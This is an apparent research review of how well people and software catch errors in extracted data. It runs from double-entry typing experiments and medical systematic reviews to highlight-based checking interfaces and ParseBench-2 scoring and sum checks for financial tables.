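In *Preventing human error*, Barchard and Pace (2011) randomly assigned 195 students to enter 30 data sheets in one of three ways. The single-entry group typed the data once. The visual-checking group typed the data once and then compared the screen with the paper. The double-entry group typed everything twice so that a program could point out any differences. Visual checking left 2958% more errors than double entry and was not significantly better than single entry.

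"2958% more" means about 31 times as many. In early figures from the experiment, people averaged 0.38 errors in 1,260 items with double entry, 11.09 with visual checking and 11.97 with single entry. The visual checkers therefore got about 99% of the items right, mainly because they typed well. If the groups typed equally well, visual checking removed only about 7% of the errors, although it took 25% longer than typing the data once.

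Accuracy varied widely between people. Four of the 66 students assigned to visual checking got at least 5% of the items wrong, which is 63 or more errors each. Nobody in the double-entry group made that many errors.

Two other students in the visual checking group typed two questionnaires in the wrong order, which put the answers under the wrong headings, much like reading the wrong column of a table. They didn't correct this when they checked their entries against the paper. For one of them, the swap reversed the difference between men and women on one questionnaire. A simple automatic range check could have caught the mix-up, because each student had about 130 values outside the allowed range. Two people are not much evidence, but they show that a person can compare a whole data set with its source and still leave values under the wrong heading.

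These students were checking their own typing, whereas someone who checks a model's answers is looking for another's mistakes. *Check It* (Johnson, Verenikina and colleagues, 2011) came closer to that task by planting errors in data that had already been typed. Each of its 38 students checked 680 items. Visual checking left an average of 12.42 errors, double entry left 0.47, and having the study administrator read the paper sheets aloud while the student watched the screen left 1.14.

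A later experiment with planted errors found a much smaller gap. In *Double Entry* (Maxim, Curtis and colleagues, 2015), 101 students checked 520 items each, and visual checking left 2.4 times as many errors as double entry.

**Errors left by visual checking, compared with double entry**

| Experiment | Students in all groups | Source of the errors | Ratio of errors left |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Barchard and Pace | 195 | The students' own typing | 31 |
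| Johnson and colleagues | 38 | Planted by the researchers | 26 |
| Maxim and colleagues | 101 | Planted by the researchers | 2.4 |

The ratio is unstable because double entry leaves so few errors. In the experiment by Johnson and colleagues, the 19 students who used double entry left about nine errors in total. If one careless student had left 20 more, the ratio would have fallen from 26 to about 8. The experiments consistently show that double entry is more accurate, but they don't establish by how much.

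Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, confirmed the advantage of double entry in a study of 412 students. The same laboratory ran all these experiments, and some of the reports may share participants, so the results aren't fully independent.

Barchard and colleagues also found that whenever students using double entry left an error, they had made the two versions match each other but not the paper original, sometimes introducing a new error. The students may have treated the program's warning as a request to remove the difference. Barchard and colleagues suggest having a new person resolve the mismatches. Someone checking a model's answers could similarly change a correct figure to match an earlier report or their own faulty calculation.

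### Does more time help?

The main argument for visual checking is that double entry is slower. In the experiment by Maxim and colleagues, double entry took 45% longer. If visual checkers could catch the same errors in that extra time, there would be less reason to type everything again.

*Full speed ahead* (Angosta, Ebmeyer and colleagues, 2016) compared time and accuracy for 154 students who used four checking methods. The correlation (0.14) was not statistically significant, and time accounted for only about 2% of the variation in accuracy. However, the least accurate students spent very little time, and those who spent the most time were very accurate.

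Many students had perfect scores, which makes any effect of time harder to see. The analysis also combined all four methods. Double entry tends to be slower and more accurate, so even the weak correlation could partly reflect the method rather than the time spent. The results suggest that rushing is risky, but they don't show that a careful visual checker gains much by slowing down further.

### Why mistakes in financial tables should be harder to catch

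In the typing experiments, most errors were visible in a direct comparison, such as a 3 on paper and a 5 on the screen. A scale, sign, column or footnote mistake can leave the digits matching, so a checker who compares only the digits can miss it.

The chance of catching such a mistake can be written as

$$P(\text{caught}) = P(\text{looks}) \times P(\text{notices} \mid \text{looks})$$

A checker can catch a mistake only by looking at the part of the page that shows it, such as a column header. Suppose a checker reads the header for one figure in four, and notices 90% of the wrong columns when they do. They would catch 0.25 × 0.9 = 22.5% of the column mistakes. Spending longer on the digits wouldn't change this, and a second look at them could even make the checker more confident in a wrong answer.

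The amount of extra work depends on the type of mistake.

**What a checker has to look at, besides the digits**

| Mistake | Where it shows | How often to look |
|---|---|---|
| Scale or unit | Caption, column header or nearby text | Once per table, and at every exception |
| Sign | Parentheses, and the wording of the row label | For every figure |
| Wrong row or column | Row label and column header | For every figure |
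| Missing footnote | The mark, the note, and any figures calculated from the marked one | For every marked figure and its totals |

A scale mistake should be the easiest to catch with a fixed routine, because the scale in the caption applies to most of the table. It may also be the easiest to catch from memory. An analyst who follows a company with revenue of about $50 million will probably notice an answer of $53.7 billion, even without seeing the page. A figure taken from the next column is harder to catch from memory, because last year's revenue is usually plausible for this year. A wrong sign is somewhere in between, because a large loss stands out at a profitable company, but a small tax benefit looks as normal as a small tax expense.

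These mistakes are probably also harder to catch because they are rare. Psychologists have found that people miss rare targets more often than common ones in visual search tasks, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage. In Nandula's test, Qwen3.5-9B made about one such mistake in 28 answers. At that rate, a checker would see many correct figures between mistakes and might start to expect the next figure to be correct.

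Everything in this section is inference, because no published experiment seems to have planted scale, sign, column and footnote mistakes in financial tables and counted how many of each kind people caught. The evidence comes from mistakes that people missed in practice, such as the missing minus sign at Fidelity and the wrong signs and scales in XBRL filings. These show that professional review can fail, but we can't calculate a catch rate from them because nobody counts the mistakes that reviewers corrected before publication.

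### Checking by working out the answer again

A checker can be more thorough by answering the question independently and comparing the results. This can reveal a wrong column or sign even when the model's number is on the page. But it works only if the checker can answer the question, and the human scores on FinQA and TAT-QA roughly indicate who can.

Finance experts scored far higher than crowd workers on FinQA. On TAT-QA, people scored 84.1% on exact match and 90.8% on F1. In both tests, people answered the questions from scratch. Checking a proposed answer may be easier because the answer suggests where to look, but seeing it may also make the checker more likely to accept the model's mistake.

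When a model is usually right, most of an expert's disagreements with it can be false alarms. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 950 right. An expert who matches the FinQA experts' accuracy of 91.16%, with mistakes spread evenly across the questions, will disagree with about 84 of the right answers. If the expert also disagrees with all 50 wrong answers, about 63% of the 134 disagreements will be false alarms. Under the same assumptions, a crowd worker who matches the FinQA crowd workers' accuracy of 50.68% will disagree with about 469 right answers, and about 90% of their disagreements will be false alarms.

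A disagreement between the checker and the model is therefore a reason to go back to the page rather than replace the model's answer. This matters more as models improve, because a larger share of the disagreements will come from the checker's mistakes. People without financial training are also poorly suited to this check. The crowd workers couldn't find the right answer to a question about a single page about half the time, so many of them would probably only be able to compare digits.

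The experts may have lost some points because questions were ambiguous or gold answers were wrong. The two FinQA experts sometimes disagreed, so even a checker who understood accounting perfectly might not score 100%.

### How much a second reader catches in medical reviews

Medical researchers have studied a task closer to financial extraction. For a systematic review, which combines the results of earlier studies, they copy data from published articles into standard tables. They have to pick the right patient group, outcome and time point, so they can copy a number correctly and still have the wrong one.

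*Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* (Gartlehner, 2025) compiles error rates from earlier work. The error rate was 34% to 36% when one person extracted the data, 16% to 24% when a second person verified it, and 14% to 16% when two people extracted it independently.

Comparing the ranges suggests that a second reader removes 30% to 55% of the errors. This estimate is rough because the ranges combine studies that may have defined errors differently, but it is far higher than the 7% in the typing experiment. One likely reason is that the first reader had left many more errors to find. Another is that the second reader, as a different person, was less likely to repeat the first one's misunderstanding.

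*Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* (Mathes, Klassen and Pieper, 2017) describes a direct comparison by Buscemi and colleagues, using 30 clinical trials. Here too, independent extraction by two people had a lower error rate than extraction by one person with verification by another, though the advantage was much smaller than that of double entry in the early typing experiments. Independent extraction took 49 minutes longer on average, and the choice of method made little difference to the combined medical results.

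Mathes and colleagues report a "risk difference" of 21.7% between the two methods' error rates, which would normally mean percentage points. But Gartlehner cites the same experiment for his ranges of error rates, in which the two methods can differ by at most 10 points. The 21.7% is therefore probably a relative difference, such as a fall from 18% to about 14%. If so, Mathes and colleagues copied the number correctly but confused percent with percentage points in their published review of extraction errors.

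Cross-checking against a second person's independent extraction doesn't remove most errors. In *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis*, Tang, Wang and colleagues had 100 people extract data on side effects from trials. Cross-checking cut the share of studies with errors by about a third, from 64.65% to 44.88% for drug trials and from 59.90% to 39.54% for trials of other treatments.

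Typing slips are mostly random, so two typists rarely make the same one. But two people may misread a table for the same reason, such as a confusing header, and their answers will then agree. This could explain why a second extraction helped less in the medical trial than double entry did in the typing experiments. Double entry will probably also help less when a financial table is ambiguous, whether people or programs produce the two readings.

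### People checking Claude's extractions

The largest test of people checking AI-extracted data seems to be *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025). It ran within six real systematic reviews and covered 63 studies and 9,341 data items. Claude extracted the data and a person verified it in one arm, while people did both jobs in the other. Adjudicators who didn't know which arm an answer came from then judged the differences.

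**Results after human checking, in percent of data items**

| | Claude and a human checker | People only |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct | 91.0 | 89.0 |
| Incorrect | 9.0 | 11.0 |
| Major errors | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Missed data | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Misallocated data | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Incorrect calculations | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Fabricated data | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Gartlehner and colleagues define a major error as one that could lead to wrong conclusions if nobody corrects it. The arms with and without Claude were too close on major errors to show a clear difference. The arm with Claude was slightly more accurate overall, and its median time per study was 84 minutes, compared with 125 without Claude. In the review on nerve blocks for pain after surgery, however, the median was 85 minutes with Claude and 60 without.

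Misallocated data, which presumably means correct data recorded in the wrong place, is the category closest to a wrong-cell mistake. It made up 1.8% of the items in the arm with Claude, or about 170 items, even after a person had checked them. People working without Claude made this mistake in nearly the same share of items, so it is hard to eliminate whoever makes the first draft.

Fabricated data was the only type of error that was more common with Claude. About 75 fabricated items remained after visual checking, although they should be especially easy to catch because a checker who looks for an invented number on the page should not find it. The checkers may not have looked up every item, or may have assumed that Claude had calculated the number from others in the article. In an earlier test, Claude legitimately worked out the number of women in a trial from the number of men.

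These errors remained after checking. We don't know how many Claude made beforehand, so we can't tell whether the checkers caught most of its mistakes or only a few. The true error rates may also be somewhat higher. Adjudicators went back to the articles when the two arms disagreed, so a mistake that both arms made would probably have counted as correct. The arms agreed on 77.2% of the items.

### Why this doesn't contradict the typing experiments

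The medical study seems to support human checking, and the typing experiments by Barchard and her colleagues seem to be a reason to abandon it, because the two compared different things. The medical study compared first drafts produced by Claude with first drafts produced by a person, and a person checked the data in both arms. The typing experiments compared methods of checking. It's quite possible both that Claude produces drafts about as good as a person's and that checking drafts by eye misses many errors.

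The people and the time available were different too. The medical checkers worked on real reviews in their own field, while the students took part for course credit. Extraction and checking together took 84 minutes per study, or roughly 34 seconds for each of about 148 items. The students in the experiment by Johnson and colleagues had a 90-minute session for videos, practice and 680 items, so they spent less than 8 seconds on each item.

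Reviewers in the medical task also have to search the article for missing items, and may notice on the way that a number belongs to another patient group. Someone checking a list of extracted financial figures can skip this reading by searching for each figure's digits. Financial checkers would probably do better if they had to write down the row, period, scale and sign before seeing the model's answer, but nobody seems to have tested this.

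### Newer studies

There is still little evidence from 2026. *Human versus artificial intelligence for data extraction in systematic literature reviews*, a review of studies published since January 2025, concludes that AI-assisted extraction is about as accurate as human extraction. However, accuracy was only 37.0% to 66.7% in some tasks involving clinical trials and regulatory documents. An average across such different tasks is a poor guide to how carefully to check a particular table.

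Costs, the closest medical equivalent of financial figures, seem especially difficult to extract. In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a health economics case study, AI-assisted extraction was 72.93% accurate overall. On average, 25.37% of cost items were incorrect, compared with 8.93% of patient characteristics, where missing data was the bigger problem. A cost usually depends on a currency, a year, a period and whether it is per patient or for everyone, so it can be wrong even when the digits are right. The breakdown doesn't show whether the cost errors were of this kind, or how well people catch such mistakes.

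A planned study could come closer to measuring that. The protocol for *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) describes a comparison on 100 clinical trials, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a human checker in one arm and two people in the other. The researchers also plan to test whether Claude can find its own errors in the answers it gave before the human check. They could use the same answers to count how many of Claude's mistakes the checker caught and sort them by type. But they will judge accuracy only where the two arms disagree, so if both take the same number from the wrong column, it will count as correct.

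## Whether highlights and source links help the checker

Many tools that answer questions about documents also point to the evidence, commonly by highlighting a cell, linking to the source page, quoting a passage or displaying a calculation. These aids all save the checker time searching, but they help catch unit, scale, sign and footnote mistakes in financial tables only if they show more than the digits.

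A box around a single cell helps the checker least. If a model reports the invented company's 2025 revenue as $53.7 billion, a box around 53,700 lets the checker confirm the digits but draws attention away from the words "in thousands of dollars".

To reveal a scale or unit mistake, a highlight or source link has to show the scale line, the currency and any exception for that row. To reveal a sign mistake, it has to show both parentheses and the full row label. Checkers can spot a wrong row or column only if they see the row label and every level of the column header. They can spot a missing footnote only if they see the footnote mark and the text of the note, even if the note is on another page.

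A page link gives the checker access to all of this, but the checker still has to find it on the page. A quoted passage can leave out the column header, as in the Bank of America case, where the model quoted the right line but took the wrong number from it. Automatic citation checking with AtomCite is similarly limited because it confirms the page but not the cell.

A displayed calculation is most useful when it includes labels. If someone asks about total revenue and the model uses product revenue instead, they can see the mistake in "2025 product revenue minus 2024 product revenue" but not in "41,200 − 38,600".

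Highlights and source links can also point to the wrong place. *TableTale* (2026) describes software that links statements in scientific papers to the table cells they refer to. The links were right 87.9% of the time for simple tables, but only 62.0% for complex ones.

### Faster checking, but more wrong answers accepted

The clearest evidence on highlights comes from *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), a study of text questions. Language models wrote out their reasoning and marked the facts they took from the question. Colored highlights then showed which part of the answer relied on which part of the question.

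The team chose 120 of these answers, half of them wrong, and made a second version of each without highlights. The answers were to arithmetic word problems and questions about short passages. Each of 63 students judged ten answers, either all with highlights or all without, and had up to two minutes for each.

**Students' results with and without highlights**

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
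|---|---:|---:|
| Average time per answer | 47.26 seconds | 62.38 seconds |
| Right answers judged correctly | 84.48% | 78.82% |
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 54.83% | 72.21% |

Highlights cut the time students took to check answers by about 24% and helped them recognize right answers. But students accepted 45% of the wrong answers with highlights, compared with 28% without them.

Whether highlights raise overall accuracy depends on how often the model is right. If the model's accuracy is M, the checker's overall accuracy is

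$$P = M \times H_{\text{right}} + (1 - M) \times H_{\text{wrong}}$$

where the two H values are the checker's accuracy on right and wrong answers. In the study, M was 50%, so highlights lowered overall accuracy from 75.5% to 69.7%. The two conditions break even when the model is right about 75% of the time. Above that, highlights raise overall accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues estimated an average gain of 3.33 percentage points on a range of benchmarks, assuming that people would judge right and wrong answers as well as the students did.

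That gain can hide an increase in accepted mistakes. Suppose a model gives 950 right answers and 50 wrong ones, and people check them as accurately as these students did.

**Expected results for 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong**

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right answers rejected | 147 | 201 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 23 | 14 |
| Overall accuracy of the checker | 83.0% | 78.5% |

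With highlights, checkers raise 54 fewer false alarms but miss nine more mistakes. A false alarm usually means a second look at the page, while a missed mistake stays in the data. For most financial work, highlights would therefore probably do more harm than good, even though overall accuracy is higher. As models improve, overall accuracy becomes even less informative because it depends more on how checkers handle correct answers.

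The size of the effect is uncertain. Accuracy varied widely between students, and when a student ran out of time, the team recorded that the student had judged the answer wrong. The group without highlights was slower, so it probably ran out of time more often. This would have raised its score on wrong answers and lowered its score on right ones, which could explain part of both differences between the groups.

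One wrong answer that students accepted suggests how highlights can mislead. The question was how many field goals a football player kicked in the fourth quarter. The model counted two and missed a third, which it did not highlight. A student who followed the highlights would have found both of the counted field goals and had no prompt to look for another. In a financial table, a box around the 2024 figure could similarly draw attention away from the 2025 figure beside it.

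These questions were much easier to check than a scanned financial table because all the information was in a short text on the screen, with no headers to match and no notes on other pages. It's unclear whether highlights would do more harm in a table, because the context is easier to miss, or less harm, because they would save more searching.

### Seeing the answer first

People may accept wrong answers partly because they look for evidence that agrees with what they have just read. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports this in a small study of an AI system that answers questions about food and disease. Two food science students and three computer science students used an ordinary chat window beside tables of the retrieved evidence. The researchers had altered the system to make mistakes and told the participants it might.

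The participants generally read the answer first and then searched the tables for matching entries, which is close to searching a financial page for the digits in an answer. One was satisfied after checking "a couple of strings of information". Another skipped the check when the answer matched expectations.

Lee and colleagues then built VArify, which displays a summary of the evidence and a diagram before the answer. Users can see the answer only after ticking a box to confirm that they have reviewed the evidence. Five food science students and a senior researcher tried it, with mixed results. One searched the diagram for answers before ticking the box, another found the delay confusing, and two sometimes overlooked the box.

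The case most relevant to table extraction involves a participant who wondered why a question about heart disease had produced so little evidence. VArify had matched "heart disease" to "pulmonary heart disease", a narrower condition, much as a model might take a figure from a similarly named row. The participant found the mismatch because VArify displayed the matched name along with the result.

A language model writes VArify's first summary, so the summary can omit or distort information before the user sees the answer. Lee and colleagues don't claim that the design improves checking, and recommend a controlled comparison with planted errors.

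Two studies of people checking AI answers found larger differences between aids. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared different kinds of help from an AI assistant in fact-checking. When people saw only the assistant's evidence and search results, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on cases the assistant had judged correctly. On cases it had judged wrongly, they scored 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, so the evidence did no apparent harm. Other forms of help led people to rely too much on the assistant. The comparison covers only cases where the assistant had low confidence, so it may not apply when a model confidently picks the wrong column.

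*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) tested a task closer to document extraction, in which people checked AI answers using a full PDF, passages retrieved from it, or an explanation written by a language model. Passages and explanations both made checking faster, but explanations made people more likely to accept wrong answers. The study recommends retrieved passages for simple checks and suggests that the whole PDF may be better for complex ones. Checking a financial figure can be complex even when it looks simple, because the figure's scale, header and note may be in three different places.

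### Showing enough evidence

A short passage is quicker to read but may leave out something the checker needs. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (Alt, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of choosing sentences for people who check claims. In one, a language model selected a fixed set. In the other, it ranked all the sentences by usefulness, and the checker could keep reading until the evidence seemed sufficient.

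Five people with a computer science background used both methods on 100 claims, mostly about topics from Wikipedia.

**Results of the evidence-ranking study**

| | Ranked sentences | Fixed selection |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct verdict | 94% | 74% |
| Wrong verdict | 1% | 3% |
| Could not decide | 5% | 23% |
| Average sentences read | 2.48 | 3.85 |

Most of the 20-point difference comes from people who couldn't decide because the fixed selection left out something they needed. Wrong verdicts were rare with both methods, so the study is better evidence for showing enough context than for helping people notice errors.

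One of the claims in the paper is that an album was by a band from New York City. Checking it requires two sentences, one that names the band and one that gives the city where the band formed, Indianapolis. A number and its column header must likewise be read together, but missing context can be harder to notice in a table. Someone who doesn't know where the band formed can tell that information is missing, but someone who sees a cropped cell containing 53,700 may not realize that a scale line is missing, and may give a confident verdict instead of saying "can't decide".

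### Checking a proposed calculation

*Verifying Text Summaries of Relational Data Sets* (Jo, Trummer and colleagues, 2018) describes AggChecker, an early tool for checking the numbers in an article against a database. It displays the calculation instead of a passage. For each number, AggChecker generates possible database queries in SQL, runs them, and compares the results with the number in the article. It then colors the number according to how likely it is to be wrong.

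The user can hover over a number to read a plain-language description of the most likely query. If the query doesn't match the sentence, the user can choose another or build one. The user therefore checks what the software calculated as well as whether two numbers agree.

Eight participants, seven of them computer science majors, checked six articles, alternating between AggChecker and plain SQL. They found all the errors with AggChecker and 30% with SQL, and worked about six times faster with AggChecker. But the six articles contained only three errors, so eight people had at most 24 chances to find one, split between the two tools. The results are encouraging, but the percentages could easily change in a larger study.

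Jo and colleagues also had crowd workers check articles with either AggChecker or a spreadsheet. On a whole article, 19 workers with AggChecker found 56% of the errors, and 13 with a spreadsheet found none. On two sentences from another article, with a small data set and double the pay, workers found 86% with AggChecker and 42% with a spreadsheet. AggChecker did better on both tasks, but the tasks can be compared with each other only roughly because the article and pay also changed.

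Some of the benefit came from not having to write queries. In the first study, participants chose one of AggChecker's top five suggestions for 82.6% of the numbers. A checker with a financial table would save less work, because reading a cell is easier than writing SQL. The databases were also clean and machine-readable, so nobody had to find a scale line or notice faint parentheses in a scan.

AggChecker's method could also miss mistakes in a table with many repeated or similar figures. If a query's result matches the number in the text, the method counts that as evidence that it has found the right query. This usually helps, because most published numbers are right. But if a model reports 38,600 as the invented company's 2025 product revenue, a tool of this kind might choose the query for 2024, whose result matches, and mark the number as correct. The user could still catch the mistake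 by reading the year in the description.

### A study that used financial tables

In *TEN*, Mehrotra, Kumar and colleagues (2025) studied the task closest to checking extracted financial tables. Their 21 participants regularly used spreadsheets and had some experience with financial tables. Each participant compared two to four tables from real financial documents with versions that software had rebuilt from plain text, and corrected the mistakes in Excel.

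Two versions of the software produced the tables. Participants rated one version's tables as more accurate, but there was no significant difference in how hard they found the tables to verify. The study didn't test highlights or links.

The study also can't show how many mistakes people miss, because the person running the session gave a hint if a participant overlooked a crucial error, such as a missing row. In pilot sessions, people had often concentrated on fonts, spacing and formulas, so the team told later participants to focus on the structure and data. This suggests that checkers need to know which kinds of mistakes matter, even when the whole source table is in front of them.

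### Two designs for a checking screen

The first design would show the cell and its context together. For the 2025 operating costs in the invented table, the screen would display these pieces of the page image beside the model's answer:

| Part of the page | What the checker sees |
|---|---|
| Scale line | in thousands of dollars |
| Column header | 2025 |
| Row label | Operating costs(1) |
| Cell | (55,100) |
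| Note | (1) The 2025 figure excludes a business sold in June 2025; 2024 is not restated. |

The pieces shown to the checker should come from the page image because extracted text can lose parentheses and footnote marks. A program should find the headers from the cell's position rather than rely on the model to name them, because a model that took a figure from the 2024 column could present it under the 2025 header. The full table should also stay visible so that the checker can notice a row that fits better or an exception to the scale line.

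The evidence-ranking study supports showing checkers everything they need, and the fact-checking study suggests that evidence without a verdict is safer than other forms of help. But a neat display of five matching pieces might make a wrong answer more convincing, as highlights did for the students. Faster or more pleasant checking would therefore be a poor reason to adopt the design.

The second design would hide the model's answer until the checker has entered the value with its sign, scale and period. A program would then compare the two answers, as in double entry. This prevents the checker from searching for the model's digits, but it takes extra time and produces false alarms, as independent checks usually do.

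A less demanding version could show the highlighted cell and ask the checker only for its period, scale and sign before revealing the answer. This would direct attention to the context, but the checker would catch a wrong row only if they also had to name the row.

The closest evidence for hiding the model's answer from checkers is mixed. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions where a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's top two answers raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right and by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, when it was wrong. Another group answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the model's answer.

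That group showed fewer signs of relying too much on the model. However, it scored 25.1 points lower than the group with two answers when the model was right, and the two groups did not differ significantly when the model was wrong. Hiding the answer therefore removed useful help without clearly helping people catch more mistakes. Reading a single table cell is easier than answering many of those questions, so hiding the answer might reduce accuracy less for financial figures.

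Researchers have also asked people to read or highlight a source first. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists an earlier experiment of this kind, in which researchers planted false content in a writing task and recorded whether people copied or corrected it. Nobody seems to have tested either design on scanned financial tables with planted scale, sign, column and footnote mistakes.

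Such a test would need many more wrong answers than most of these studies had. Suppose people catch 55% of a certain kind of mistake with one display and 72% with another, about the difference found in the highlighting study. By a standard calculation, a test would need about 125 judgements of wrong answers per display to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Testing four kinds of mistakes with two displays would therefore take about 1,000 judgements of wrong answers, plus a larger number of right answers if mistakes are to be as rare as in real work. The total would need to be higher if each person judged several answers, because one person's judgements tend to be alike.

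## What automatic scores and checks catch

Software can check every figure in a document at little cost, without the lapses in concentration that people can have when most figures are right. In a benchmark, a program can score a model's output by comparing it with a correct version of each page that someone has prepared. A new filing has no such version, so a program can only look for signs of error, such as a column that doesn't add up to its stated total.

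Many scores measure how similar two texts are, so they are poor at finding the mistakes discussed here. Suppose a page of 3,000 characters includes the invented table. If software drops the parentheses around the 2025 operating loss, the loss becomes a profit, but only two characters are missing and a character-matching score falls to 99.93%. If it keeps every sign but leaves out the commas in the numbers, the change is harmless, but 12 characters are missing and the score falls six times as far, to 99.6%.

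Scores designed for tables can have the same problem, because they average over all the cells. *ParseBench-2* reports that the table score in its predecessor, ParseBench-1, was 98.7 out of 100 for a 459-cell table with ten wrong numbers. In another example, a table with its rows and columns swapped scored only 13.2, although every value still had the right labels.

### Scores that reflect how serious a mistake is

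LlamaIndex, the company behind ParseBench-2, tried to fix this in November 2026 by first deciding how much each kind of mistake should lower the score. The team planted one change at a time in correct outputs and measured how far the score fell. AI coding agents then revised the scoring program, under human review, to bring those drops closer to the targets.

**Severity levels in ParseBench-2, with examples from tables**

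| Level | Examples | Required fall in the score, out of 100 |
|---|---|---:|
| Critical | Lost minus sign; wrong year in a column header; footnote mark read as a digit | At least 10 |
| Major | Missing units; lost title row that states the unit | At least 5 |
| Minor | Missing commas in large numbers | 1 to 25 |
| Harmless | A dash in an empty cell | None |

The policy rates a lost title row as major rather than critical because it reserves "critical" for changes that can mislead a reader and treats a visible gap as less serious. But a missing scale line doesn't always leave a visible gap. The same policy rates a lost scale in a chart as critical, which seems the better choice for financial tables too. Users can change the severity levels and recalculate the scores.

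The scoring program stores each value with its full row label and column header, so a number under the wrong year no longer matches. It then calculates two scores. The parsing score, m, measures how much of the content the output preserves. The severity cap, c, limits the final score when there are serious errors:

$$S = \min(m, c)$$

$$c = \max\big(0,\; 1 - 0.10\,n_C - 0.05\,n_M - \min(0.15,\; 0.01\,n_m)\big)$$

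Here n_C, n_M and n_m are the numbers of critical, major and minor errors. In a table with N cells, where N is more than 80, the first error at each level counts in full and each later one counts as 80/N of an error.

The invented table has 14 values. If one loses its minus sign, the parsing score is at least 13/14, or 92.9%, but the cap lowers the final score to 90%. In a 459-cell table, the same mistake would leave a parsing score of at least 99.8%, and the final score would still be 90%.

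With ten wrong numbers in the larger table, the parsing score is 97.8%. The critical errors count as 1 + 9 × 80/459 = 2.57, which gives a cap of 74.3% and a final score of about 74 instead of 98.7. This calculation assumes the errors are spread across columns, because the program counts three or more errors of the same severity in one column as a single error.

The team compared scoring methods using a summary score that starts at 100 and loses points whenever a method deducts too much or too little for a planted change. Harmless changes count as much as the three levels of error combined. On tables, the new method scored 87.8, the best of the other methods scored 58.2, and the ParseBench-1 score got −9.7. Without the cap, the new method would have scored 50.0.

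These numbers are not percentages of errors caught. The ParseBench-1 score did badly mainly because it penalized 80% of the harmless changes, which lowered its result by 80 points. It lost about 30 more points for how it handled real errors.

The comparison also favors the new method because the team tuned it on the same kinds of planted changes used in the test. After one revision, the method penalized a wrongly inserted decimal point enough in 98% of tables, up from 56%. The other methods were not designed to follow this policy. The 87.8 therefore shows that a score can follow stated priorities, but it doesn't show how well such a score would handle new kinds of mistakes.

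LlamaIndex also has a commercial interest in the results. It sells LlamaParse, and the most expensive version tested came first among 44 systems, with an overall score of 90.1. The best system from another company, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 85.7. On tables alone, the gap was only half a point (94.6 against 94.1).

### Using a language model as the judge

A language model could compare two outputs without a detailed scoring program. The ParseBench-2 team tested this with Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and instructions published by Reducto, a competitor of LlamaIndex. The model received a page and two versions of its content, and chose the better version or called a tie.

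It usually preferred a correct version to one with an error, but when both had errors, it chose the one with the more severe error in 29% of comparisons. It also often preferred one of two versions that differed only in a harmless way.

The test used one page per error type and one judgment per comparison, and the team ranked the errors by its own policy. A larger model with more detailed instructions might do better. Still, the result is a reason for caution when a model must choose between two imperfect answers, such as one with a spelling mistake and one with a lost minus sign.

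### What sums can and can't detect

A program can check a new table without a correct version by using the relationships between its figures. Each column of the invented table has three:

- Product revenue + service revenue = total revenue
- Total revenue + operating costs = operating income
- Operating income + tax = net income

Parentheses here indicate that costs are negative. For 2025, 41,200 + 12,500 = 53,700, then 53,700 − 55,100 = −1,400, and finally −1,400 + 300 = −1,100.

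If a model gets the scale of the whole table wrong, it multiplies every figure by the same number k. The sums still hold, because

$$ka + kb = k(a + b)$$

Multiplying every row and the total by the same number leaves the sum correct, so a sum check can't distinguish thousands from millions or dollars from euros. It also misses a reversal of every sign, which is the same as multiplying by −1. It does catch a scale mistake in only one row. If a model converts product revenue to full dollars and leaves the rest in thousands, the rows become 41,200,000 and 12,500, which don't add up to the total of 53,700.

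A single flipped sign is also easy to detect. If the operating loss of 1,400 becomes a profit, the second and third sums are both off by 2,800. Operating income is the only figure in both sums, so it is probably the wrong one. If only the tax benefit flips, only the third sum is off, by 600. Half of that is 300, the size of the tax benefit, which suggests that its sign is wrong.

The program needs a rule for which figures to add and which to subtract. Some companies print costs without parentheses, so a program might accept either 53,700 + 55,100 or 53,700 − 55,100. It would then work on more tables but would no longer detect missing parentheses around costs.

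Rounding can also hide a flipped sign. If a company rounds seven items and their total to the nearest million, each of the eight figures can be off by up to 0.5 million, so the sum of the printed items can differ from the printed total by as much as 4 million. A program that allows for this difference can miss a flipped sign on an item of 1 or 2 million, which changes the sum by only 2 or 4 million. Checking sums also can't catch errors in figures that aren't part of any sum, such as earnings per share.

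Swapping the two columns also passes the sum checks, because each sum uses figures from only one year. The table then wrongly shows a profit of $3.3 million for 2025. Swapping the labels of product and service revenue passes too, because the order of addition doesn't matter.

Sums do catch a single number taken from the wrong column if the model extracts the whole table. If it gives 38,600 as product revenue for 2025, the first sum is off by 2,600. But if the model answers only one question, it gives no other numbers to sum. A program could extract the table separately and check its sums, but the model could still choose the wrong figure, as in the Bank of America case.

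A wrong-cell match and a missing footnote don't change any value, so arithmetic can't detect them.

### Checks that use other information

Checking other financial statements can catch some errors that checking the sums misses. The balance sheet, for example, shows retained earnings, the profits a company has kept over the years. If the invented company had retained earnings of 9,000 at the end of 2024 and paid no dividend, its loss of 1,100 should leave 7,900 at the end of 2025.

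If a model swaps the years on both statements, it reports 7,900 for 2024, a profit of 3,300 for 2025, and 9,000 for the end of 2025. The check fails because 7,900 + 3,300 is 11,200, not 9,000. The check catches the swap because it depends on the order of the years, but it can't detect a scale mistake that affects both statements equally.

Comparison with last year's report can detect a scale error that makes every figure in a table a thousand times too large, provided the earlier figures have the right scale. Revenue might appear to rise from $51.1 million to $53.7 billion, about a thousandfold increase. Comparing the table's own columns wouldn't help, because both would have the same error.

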